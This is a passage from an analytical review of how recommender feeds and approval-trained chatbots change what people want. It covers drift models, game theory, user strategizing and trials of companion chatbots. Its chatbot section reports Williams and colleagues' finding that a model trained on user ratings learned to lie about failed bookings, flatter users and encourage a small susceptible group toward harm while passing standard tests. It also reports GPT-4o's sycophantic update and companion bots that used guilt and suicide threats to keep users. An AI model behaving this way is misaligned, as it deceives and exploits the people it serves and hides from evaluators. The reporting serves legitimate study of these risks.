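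The proof depends heavily on the assumption that a person's preferences are always a fixed function of the system's estimate, so nothing outside the feed can hold them in place. In Rossi and colleagues' model, the reader's old beliefs pull her back, and her opinion settles. Whether drift stops therefore depends less on the recommender's mathematics than on whether something outside the feed, such as old beliefs, holds people's preferences in place. Neither paper measures this.

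In simulations, Kalimeris and colleagues found that more sensitive users drifted faster, and that users drifted less when the system updated its estimate more slowly. The system also found items that matched a person's interests even when those items made up only 0.1 per cent of the catalogue.

They also ran a three-week trial on Facebook. Each group had about 37,000 people for whom more than a quarter of the recommended videos in a week probably contained borderline nudity. For the treatment group, the researchers cut the ranking scores of such videos to a tenth of their usual value. That group saw progressively fewer of these videos than the control group did, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent. The trial shows that a platform can weaken this loop without losing engagement, but not that the loop had changed anyone's tastes, because the researchers measured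 only what people saw and did.

A recommender can also reduce the attention that extreme content gets. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) addresses two findings that seem to conflict. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations reach increasingly extreme content, but records of real users suggest that most people who watch such content arrive from elsewhere, such as other websites. In the paper's simulation, extreme topics appeal strongly to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. When simulated users chose according to their own tastes, the recommender could reduce how much extreme content they watched. This shows that automated accounts are a poor substitute for people, who can decline recommendations. The simulated users' tastes never change, so the result concerns what people watch, not what they come to want.

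### A simulated user who plans and forms habits

The people in these models have preferences or opinions but no way of planning. *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, the simulation that added a recommender to an addiction model, has a more detailed user, who combines two estimates of how good each action is:

Q = w·Q(planned) + (1 − w)·Q(stored)

At w = 0 the user relies entirely on stored values, and at w = 1 entirely on planning. The recommender tries four kinds of content and keeps a running average of the user's responses to each, weighted toward recent ones. Long sessions can have unpleasant after-effects.

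The researchers ran 900 simulations for each setting. Users who planned more were more likely to find the best long-run policy. The researchers counted every user who had not found it as "addicted", so their measure can't distinguish a compulsive user from a slow learner. When they made the healthy state invisible to users by setting the chance of reaching it to zero, many more users counted as addicted. This happened even at w = 0, where the user doesn't plan and so doesn't use a model of the world. That suggests the change affected what users could reach, not only what they knew.

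*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) tests a possible remedy on the same kind of user. The recommender has two parts. One earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The other earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use. In the "paired" version, both parts learn from every interaction. In the baseline, both parts try to increase engagement.

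The simulated user can pursue a healthy goal, wait, or use social media. A brief session has a 50 per cent chance of turning into a long one, which can lead to after-effects. Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each setting and classified each 200-step stretch of the user's behaviour as healthy, addicted, balanced (alternating between social media and healthy activities) or uncertain.

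| Recommender | What happened to simulated users |
|---|---|
| Both parts increase engagement | Mostly addicted if most content was addictive; users gradually left if most was not; balanced use was rare |
| One part increases engagement, the other discourages long sessions | Less addiction and more balanced use, but many users eventually left |
| The same two parts, both learning from every interaction | Much less addiction, and the most stable balanced use |

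Livella and colleagues report that the paired system reduced addiction-like behaviour without sacrificing engagement, and that it still worked with 16 kinds of content instead of four. Their three-page paper gives no percentages for these outcomes, so the size of the improvement is unclear. They also found that the system worked better when the part that increases engagement learned more slowly, because the other part then had time to respond.

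The baseline results depend heavily on what the researchers assumed about users. The same recommender produced addiction in one population and gradual departure in another, and the only difference was how rewarding the researchers had made the content. In the simulations, long sessions also harm every user in roughly the same way, and the recommender can detect when a session has become too long. On a real platform, three hours of video might be a bad habit for one person and company during an illness for another. The simulations are useful for comparing designs, but they can't show how many real users a paired recommender would help.

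### How much an optimizer can take from a learner

Game theorists have studied a more general version of the problem, in which an optimizer plays repeatedly against a learner and tries to earn as much as possible. They usually assume that the learner has "no regret", meaning that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Regret is how much more the learner would have earned by repeating its best single action in every round.

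The benchmark for the optimizer is the Stackelberg value, which is what it would earn if it could announce its strategy in advance and the learner chose the best reply. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that under mild assumptions an optimizer can earn nearly this much per round against any no-regret learner. It can't earn more in the long run if one side's gain is always the other's loss, or if the learner has only two actions. In other games it sometimes can, as in this example, adapted from their proof. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff, then the learner's.

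| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If it announced that it would play Bottom more than half the time, the learner would choose Middle and the optimizer would lose 2. If it announced Bottom half the time or less, it could earn no more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

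Now suppose they play 100 rounds. The learner sees how many points each action would have earned and always plays the action with the highest total so far. The optimizer plays Top for 50 rounds, so the learner plays Left and the optimizer earns nothing. By then the totals are 5 for Left, −50 for Middle and 0 for Right. The optimizer then switches to Bottom. After five more rounds Left has lost its lead, and the learner plays Right for the remaining 45 rounds. Middle is now the best reply, but its low total keeps the learner from choosing it before the game ends. The optimizer earns 90 points, or 0.9 per round.

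The learner finishes with 0 points. It would also have earned 0 by always playing Middle or always playing Right, so it has no regret by the standard definition. But if it had played Middle in the 45 rounds when it played Right, it would have earned 45 points. Game theorists call this kind of missed opportunity swap regret. Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer can't beat the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero.

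People don't learn quite this way. A person with a constant learning rate gives less weight to old results, which offers some protection. If the learner in the example had stored values and a learning rate of 0.1, Middle would overtake Right seven rounds after the switch, and the optimizer would start losing 2 points a round. This protection depends on seeing how many points the other actions would have earned. Someone who learns only from the results of her own actions might never discover that Middle had improved. Similarly, a viewer who stopped going to a book group when it was dull won't necessarily find out that it has become interesting.

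The learner's payoffs never change in this game, so an optimizer can profit from someone's outdated beliefs without altering what she values. The result also falls well short of describing a feed. The optimizer knows every payoff, and Deng and colleagues left open how to calculate its best plan in general. Its guarantee also weakens with more learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an optimizer facing two learners earns less than the Stackelberg value.

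### People who plan around the algorithm

People can also learn how the optimizer learns and change their behaviour in response. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with 750 people and their own music player. They told half the participants to expect personalised recommendations at the end, and gave each participant one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. The descriptions did not affect how the player chose songs. Participants who read that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time.

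Participants who expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who did not, which suggests they were trying to improve their recommendations and not just following instructions. Nearly half of the participants said they did something similar on real platforms. Some ignored songs or videos they liked so that the system would not show them too many, while others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

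In the example of politics and sport, behaviour like this can make the loop shrink the viewer's lean. Suppose she knows that the feed exaggerates, so she clicks as though her lean were only half its true size. With g = 1.5, the loop gain falls from 1.5 to 0.75. After 50 steps, her lean of 0.02 has shrunk to about 0.006 instead of growing to 0.23. This works only if she knows roughly what the feed does and keeps acting on that knowledge when she is tired.

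Strategic behaviour can benefit the platform too. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives an example in which a platform's model can't represent a user's true tastes, so if she clicks everything she likes, it recommends items at random. If she clicks only some of the items she likes, she gets better recommendations and the platform gets more clicks. But her clicks become harder to interpret, because they reflect what she believes about this particular algorithm and may be a poor guide to what she would do under another one.

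When several people do this at once, they can all end up worse off. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) describes two firms whose software agents learn how much to produce. If both firms tell their agents their true costs, each earns 1/36. If only one firm understates its costs, its agent produces more, the rival's agent responds by producing less, and the firm earns 1/32. But if both understate their costs as much as suits them, each earns only 1/50. Viewers of a feed don't compete this way, but a recommender that learns from everyone could treat one person's strategic clicks as honest and use them to choose what others see.

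### Fast systems and slow people

The feed in the worked example responds to the viewer immediately. Suppose instead that it responds to an estimate of her preference, and that this estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the true value at each step. With g = 1.5, her lean still grows, but more slowly.

| Fraction the viewer moves per step | Fraction the feed's estimate moves per step | Steps for her lean to double, in the long run |
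|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No delay | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 159 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 159 |

The side that learns more slowly determines how fast the lean changes. In this model, whether the lean grows depends only on whether the loop gain is above 1. This is why slower updates reduced the drift in Kalimeris and colleagues' simulations but did not remove its cause.

On a real feed, the person's tastes probably change more slowly than the feed does, although her mood and expectations can change within minutes. Suppose each clip moves her preference only 0.0001 of the way towards what the feed shows, she watches 100 clips a day, and the feed responds at once with g = 1.5. In one day her lean grows from 0.02 to 0.0201. That change is too small to detect from a day's viewing, because a share measured from 100 choices typically varies by about 5 percentage points by chance. A system that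 assumes she has fixed tastes to discover is almost exactly right every day, but after a year her lean has grown sixfold, to 0.12.

The feed in this example changes her without any plan to do so. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) makes the same point about short-sighted recommenders, which can cause unwanted shifts even though they have no incentive to. A short trial would also miss the change, because her lean would grow by less than 4 per cent in a week-long test like the one Kuaishou used for OneRec-V2.

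Such a slow drift is easy to stop, however. In the example, the loop adds about 0.5 per cent to the viewer's lean each day. If friends, work and other media pulled her back towards an even split by more than that, her lean would shrink. The only comparable figure from real use is for habit. In the model that Allcott and colleagues fitted to phone use, 70 per cent of the stock of habit disappears within three weeks if nothing renews it, or between 5 and 6 per cent a day. A taste for politics may last much longer than a phone habit, but if it faded at the same rate, the viewer would have to learn more than eleven times as fast as in the example for her lean to grow at all.

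## Chatbots trained on approval and the people who use them

Feeds learn mostly from what people do, but a chatbot can also learn from what people say they like. Many chat services put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and some companies use the ratings in training. A thumbs-up is closer to a judgement than a click is, but people usually give it right after reading one reply, before any slow effect on them could show.

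Researchers have mostly studied the two halves of this loop, the model and its users, separately. They have trained models on ratings from simulated users, and they have given people a model that stayed the same for weeks.

### From a thumbs-up to a training signal

Developers first train a language model to predict text and to imitate good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The reward combines several signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

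People can't rate every reply that a model writes during training, so developers often train a second network, the reward model, to predict the ratings. If raters see two replies, A and B, and choose the better one, the standard assumption is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the score that the reward model gives a reply. This is the softmax rule for two options with β = 1, with a rater in place of the viewer. If 73 per cent of raters prefer a warm reply to a plain one, the warm reply's score ends up 1 point higher. The language model then learns to write replies that score well.

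Whichever kind of rating developers use, it applies to one reply. Like Kuaishou's score for a single video, it has no counterpart to γV(s′), the term for what comes later. Suppose warm replies make someone slightly more dependent on a chatbot over a month. Her ratings during that month don't measure the change, so training can't penalize the replies that caused it. If dependence also leads her to give more thumbs-ups, the next round of training will reinforce those replies.

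### A model that learned whom to mislead

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns when some people approve of harmful replies. The study started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each of four settings, the researchers repeatedly collected conversations with the latest version of the model, then trained it towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated ones.

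| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a wish to take drugs, steal or be violent | Encourage the wish |
| Help with a booking | Not telling the user that the booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a harmful step, such as trying smoking | The user taking the step and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the step |
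| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The same happened with larger models from another family, Gemma-2.

Real users would not all reward such replies, so the researchers also ran the therapy setting with only some users who could be won over by harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2 per cent of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else suitable advice. To see why so few are enough, suppose honest replies please 80 per cent of both groups, while harmful ones please 95 per cent of susceptible users and 20 per cent of the rest. A model that can tell the groups apart then gets the most approval by giving harmful replies only to susceptible users, however few they are.

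| How the model behaves | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 80.0% |
| Harmful with everyone | 21.5% |
| Harmful with susceptible users only | 80.3% |

A model should be honest if it can't tell susceptible users from others, but if it can, it gets slightly more approval by treating the two groups differently, however small the susceptible group is. A 0.3-point rise in average approval would not alert anyone to a problem.

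In the experiment, the model could tell users apart because it received a short description of each one. The descriptions of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the descriptions left this out. A commercial chatbot may get similar clues from its memory of past conversations.

Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Training on user feedback often left scores unchanged on published tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Having a second language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but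 in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to spot.

Williams and colleagues also let the model write out its reasoning before replying. In this reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although the researchers had not trained it on such reasoning. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so the reasoning is weak evidence of intent to manipulate.

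The main limitation is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the study can't show how many real people would approve of encouragement to steal. In three of the settings, the model also exploits user responses that stay the same, as the video system simulated by Gorman and Armstrong did. It gains by changing what the person does next only in the advice setting, and that takes just two exchanges. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the model did not become noticeably more harmful. The study is strong evidence that training on approval can reward targeting, but it doesn't address influence that builds up over weeks.

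### GPT-4o in April 2025

Something similar, though not targeted, happened in a commercial product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week at the time. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A small change in weighting can be enough to favor flattery. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two, the flattering reply scores higher once user ratings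 make up more than 40% of the weight.

| Weight on user ratings | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Below a weight of 0.4, training favours frankness. Above it, training favours flattery, although neither users nor replies have changed.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' response. The trial measured success partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had added to the training, so the users' response could not have served as an independent check.

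The episode shows that an approval signal can cause problems outside a simulation, but not how much of the flattery the signal caused. The update also changed the model's memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI's account gives no result for a version without the new signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The flattery was also easy to notice because it was so widespread, and the company might have taken much longer to find out if the model had flattered only one user in fifty.

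OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That remedy assumes that people become less satisfied with a flattering or overly friendly model over time.

### A month with an adjustable chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how people's reactions to a friendly chatbot change over a month. They first built a way to control the chatbot's friendliness.

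As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector, v, is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

h ← h + λv

Here h stands for the activations and λ for the dose. Kirk and colleagues trained the vector v on about 16,000 pairs of replies. In one reply of each pair, the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing emotion or claiming to have had experiences of its own. In the other, it was cool and formal. Adding v made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made cool, formal ones more likely. The researchers applied v to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, at doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

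Written instructions can also make a chatbot friendlier, but users can undo them. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its style halfway through a conversation, its score for relationship-seeking moved by about 4 points on a ten-point scale if instructions controlled the style, but by less than 0.25 points if a strong dose of the vector did. A check with 297 people confirmed that they noticed the differences in dose and that the text remained coherent. However, the model also became more sycophantic as the dose rose, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

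In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned about 400 people to each dose. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model could use summaries of earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people from the same pool had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

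The table compares the two relationship-seeking doses with the two relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial. Every answer was on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Question | Average difference, in points | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging is the AI? | +7.4 | Difference fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful is it? | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change |
| Are you sad that this week's conversations have finished? | +6.0 | Difference grew |
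| Do you feel connected to it and understood? | +10.3 | Difference shrank |
| Is it more like a friend than a tool? | +14.5 | No significant change |
| Will you seek AI companionship in future? | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

Over the weeks, people found the relationship-seeking model less engaging and felt less understood by it, yet became sadder about parting from it. At the end, they were also more inclined to seek AI companionship than people who had used the less relationship-seeking model, after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial answers.

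In the single-session trial, the dose had no significant effect on this intention a month later. This suggests repeated use matters, but timing could also explain the different results, because the daily users answered at the end of their last session, while the others answered weeks after their only one.

Kirk and colleagues also measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The estimated effect of relationship-seeking was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a small average effect over one month. The relationship-seeking model put people in a slightly better mood straight after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over time.

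Discussing personal matters rather than policy left people with slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month (by 0.06 standard deviations). The personal group did no worse than people who had only one session, so the personal conversations may simply have been a less useful way to spend the time. That comparison is less reliable, however, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

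These results matter for training because developers often collect ratings after single conversations. Relying on the first conversation would overstate the relationship-seeking model's average advantage in engagingness over the month by about half (11 points compared with 7.4). Waiting longer would reduce the error, but ratings would still favour this model, which people found 4 points more engaging in the twentieth conversation even though it had no measurable benefit for their wellbeing.

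### Wanting without liking?

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results as a separation between wanting and liking, which is central to Berridge and Robinson's theory of addiction. They measure liking by how likeable and engaging people found the model, and wanting mainly by how sad people were that the week's conversations had ended.

The drop in liking was small. With a relationship-seeking model, engagingness ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. With a relationship-avoiding model, they rose by 0.19 points per session, which accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing in the gap. Ratings would move in both directions like this if they partly reflected surprise. At first, a warm chatbot is better than people expect and a cold one is worse, but both impressions fade as people adjust their expectations. People might then rate a familiar conversation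 lower without enjoying it any less.

The permanent end of the conversations may also explain the rise in sadness, most of which came in the final week. In earlier weeks, people who said they were sad that the conversations had finished knew they would resume on Monday. Sadness did rise more steeply with relationship-seeking models, but people may mind more about losing a chatbot they find more appealing.

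Sadness at parting also isn't what the theory calls wanting, which is motivation triggered by cues, and an intention to seek companionship is closer to a plan than to wanting. A direct test would count how often people opened the chat unprompted, but participants in this trial were paid to talk to the model on a fixed schedule.

The trial did include one behavioural measure. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could either say goodbye to the AI or leave immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44 per cent did so. They had reported much more sadness about parting than the others (66 points compared with 36), so the choice seems partly to reflect attachment. But the rate of goodbyes did not differ significantly overall between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models. Goodbyes were most common with moderately friendly models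 but also fairly common with the coldest ones, where 16 per cent of those who said goodbye felt worse about the AI afterwards. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, although this again compares people in separate trials.

The effects of the dose don't suggest a separation either. Engagingness, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at the moderate dose of 0.5, and people liked the most intense model less and became less attached to it. If wanting had come apart from liking as it can with drugs, the most intense model might have produced strong attachment in people who didn't enjoy it. (The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.3 on the same scale, not far below the peak.)

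Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by whether their own liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers regard the 23 per cent of people whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency. But wanting rose in 68 per cent of people and liking fell in 41 per cent, so 28 per cent would have shown both changes by chance if the two were unrelated. The real figure is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together. The classification also uses only the direction of change, so a tiny decline in liking counts as much as a steep one.

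The model people were randomly assigned still affected the size of this group. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern. When the researchers compared people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking model and people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one, the difference was one more person for every 11. These comparisons are better evidence than the 23 per cent itself, though the problem with the final week's answers about sadness affects them too.

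The firmest result is that a warmer chatbot changed what people said they would look for in future, and this result doesn't depend on the theory of wanting and liking. Random assignment makes it likely that the chatbot caused the change, which is a shift in at least stated preferences. The trial ended with the last conversation, so it can't show whether the shift lasted or led anyone to seek a companion. It also didn't measure whether participants would endorse the change.

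The shift also didn't come from an optimizer learning from these people, since the researchers fixed the dose in advance and didn't train the model on participants' ratings. Some versions could use summaries of earlier conversations to adapt their replies, as a feed adapts to a viewer's recent history. Access to these summaries made people slightly more likely to see the AI as a friend but didn't affect how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it. The trial therefore shows how people respond to a type of chatbot that approval training could produce, but not how far a system could go if it kept adjusting to each person.

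### Sixteen people and their companions

People who choose a chatbot as a romantic partner may become far more attached than people in a paid trial. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in such a relationship between ages 18 and 25. Twelve also completed a diary exercise, in which they could add screenshots of important moments, and one shared a complete chat log. The participants had used services ranging from companion apps such as Replika to general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

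Most participants considered the effects positive overall. They often started using a companion because they were lonely or under pressure from exams, and they valued a partner who was always available and would not be burdened by their problems. One autistic participant used his companion to calm down between therapy appointments, and another took her medication more regularly. Several felt that they had learned to talk about their feelings or had become more confident with other people. One credited her companion for the friends she made when she started college.

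Some of the same people described harm. One skipped classes and stopped studying for exams so they could chat. Another called her relationship an addiction, and a third said she had difficulty adjusting to life without her companion and compared this to taking drugs. Seven of the 16 had broken up with a companion, and five of those had gone back. Four people thought the relationship might continue beyond the computer, for instance after death. One had stopped his medication and therapy. He saw this as a success, but Chen and Hiniker consider it risky without a therapist's involvement.

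Several participants also described changes in what they wanted from other people. Some now looked for a partner who would listen, or knew to avoid a possessive one. One man now wished for a more obedient partner, though he recognised that this was unrealistic. A woman had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend. These are the most direct descriptions in this area of how people's preferences changed, and participants endorsed some of the changes but doubted others.

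People's reasons for leaving a companion chatbot or returning to one fit more than one theory. Two people lost interest once their exams were over or they had recovered from a breakup, and another returned after a year because he was lonely. How much a person wants a companion may depend on their need for company, as a rat's desire for salt depends on its need for sodium. But returning could also be ordinary planning by someone who knows that a chatbot relieves loneliness.

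*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) uses the same interviews and chat records as evidence of how companions kept conversations going. They ended their replies with questions, agreed with the user about almost everything, asked for reassurance that the user loved them and proposed taking the relationship further. One participant's companion, based on a possessive character from a book, threatened suicide when she tried to leave. Chen and Hiniker argue that such behaviour exploits people's impulse to look after a relationship and benefits a company that profits from continued use.

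The records don't show why the companions wrote what they did. A system that had learned to maximize users' time in the app might behave this way, but so might one that imitated romantic fiction or followed a character description. Another user had created the possessive character, so the company may not have chosen its behaviour. To identify the cause, researchers would need to know how each company trained and instructed its model.

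The sample was also likely to favour people with strong experiences, because the researchers recruited partly through online communities for users of AI companions and by contacting people who had posted about their relationships. Sixteen accounts can show that certain benefits and harms occur, but not how common they are or whether the chatbot caused them.

Much of the attachment may also come from the users themselves. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues had 110 users of AI companions talk once a week to a generic chatbot with no special companion features. By the third week, their views of it had moved significantly closer to their views of their own companions. Some apparent effects of a companion's design could therefore come from what users expect of any chatbot they talk to regularly.

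### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

If a chatbot can change what people want from a relationship, it might also change their opinions without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

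| Kind of persuasion | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent change in support or opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Covert, over eight weeks | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The large effect of the open conversation is consistent with *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, mainly because they could produce a great deal of information quickly. Coached experts could match the AI when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. A chatbot that has to wait for a subject to come up and then hide its purpose has much less opportunity to present so much information.

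Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, since a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation. That is reasonable for people who never ask a chatbot about politics. But people who ask for its opinion or advice start an open conversation themselves, and may be easier to persuade.

Given the experiment's results, occasional covert arguments are unlikely to quickly change the average user's view of a policy. But the researchers chose arguments that opposed what each person already believed. People often reward agreement, so training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings would tend to make it agree with them. That might strengthen their existing opinions, an effect the experiment didn't test.

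It also measured an opinion, which people can revise when they hear a good argument. The value someone places on a chatbot's company comes from repeated experience, and learning the facts may not change it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks with a relationship-seeking model raised participants' intention to seek AI companionship by nearly 6 points on a 100-point scale, although nobody had argued for it. The two results are on different scales, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared, but the small effect of covert argument doesn't rule out a larger one from repeated reward.

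An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a chatbot persuaded half of the most susceptible 2 per cent of users and no one else, average opinion would move by 1 percentage point, the same as in the experiment. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to single out a group that made up 2 per cent of those users.

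## Deciding which influence to limit, and how

A chatbot that singles out gullible users and encourages them to steal is easy to condemn, but most influence on what people value is harder to judge. Suppose a woman installs two apps in January, a Spanish tutor and a short-video feed, and uses each for five minutes a day. By June she uses each for 40 minutes a day and feels restless if she misses a day. She is delighted about the Spanish but wishes she had never installed the feed.

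The tutor's usage log looks the same as the feed's. A rule that either banned or allowed every change to people's preferences would treat the tutor and the feed alike. Their methods can also be similar. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) note in *Recommendation and Temptation* that Luis von Ahn, who created the language app Duolingo, talks about making learning as addictive as social media, because lessons have to compete with the other apps on a phone.

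### Whose verdict on the change?

One option is to hold a system to what the woman wanted in January. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) turns this idea into a score:

r = p_t · p₀

Here p₀ is her taste at the start and p_t is her taste now, each an arrow of length 1. The score is 1 if her taste hasn't moved, 0.87 if it has turned by 30 degrees and 0 if it has turned by 90. The score can fall even if the feed always shows her the item closest to her taste. Suppose there are only two videos, one 20 degrees to each side of her taste. If the feed keeps showing one of them, her taste drifts towards it and the score falls to 0.94. If the feed picks between them at random, the two pulls roughly cancel out.

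The tutor fails this test, because she signed up in order to change. Holding people to their old preferences can also stop them from learning things they need. Tomašev and colleagues model a person's values V, an assistant's running estimate M of those values, and the values E that would suit her circumstances. Without the terms for friends and random exploration, their equations are

V ← V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)
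M ← (1 − λ)M + λV

The assistant pulls her towards its estimate with strength α, and experience pulls her towards E with strength w. Suppose she moves to Madrid, so that E jumps from 0 to 1 while V and M start at 0. If w is 0.1, she gets 65 per cent of the way to the new E in ten steps without an assistant, but 18 per cent with an assistant that has α at 0.5 and λ at 0.01. The assistant holds her back because its estimate accurately represents her past.

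Asking her in June avoids this problem. *Constructive Alignment* would allow a system's behaviour only if her dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by her final preferences, stays below a set limit. The tutor passes this test. The feed fails, but only because it didn't change how she judges it. A more thorough feed could have made her approve. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew offers a partial answer. As Tomašev and colleagues explain, he argues that choices should reflect a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Her January values would then still count even if a system had won over her June self. But someone has to choose the weights, and giving her January values a heavy weight brings back the problem of the move to Madrid.

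*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) proposes asking what people want to want. It distinguishes four combinations, shown here with examples.

| | She likes it | She dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| She is glad to feel that way | "Righteous pleasure": Spanish | "Righteous hatred": cigarettes |
| She wishes she felt otherwise | "Guilty pleasure": the feed | "Guilty hatred": exercise |

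People also have preferences about their future tastes. One researcher, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also care how their tastes and views change. Someone might welcome a new political view that came from reading but resent the same view if a feed had steered them to it. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a person's tastes, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show people what it has inferred they like and let them correct it.

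This test directly separates the tutor from the feed. Ashton and Franklin concede that it has a weakness, since a system could also influence what people want to want. They expect such preferences to be more stable. For example, a nearby burger bar changes what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy. How easily an optimizer could shift these more stable preferences is unknown.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Full-Stack Alignment*: preferences mix values with addictions, fads and social pressure, and any method of filtering them needs an outside judgement about what to remove. For example, a man may wish he didn't enjoy pop music only because his friends sneer at it. The objection is sound, but it applies to every test of this kind. It is a reason to state such judgements openly and to ask people why they wish they felt differently.

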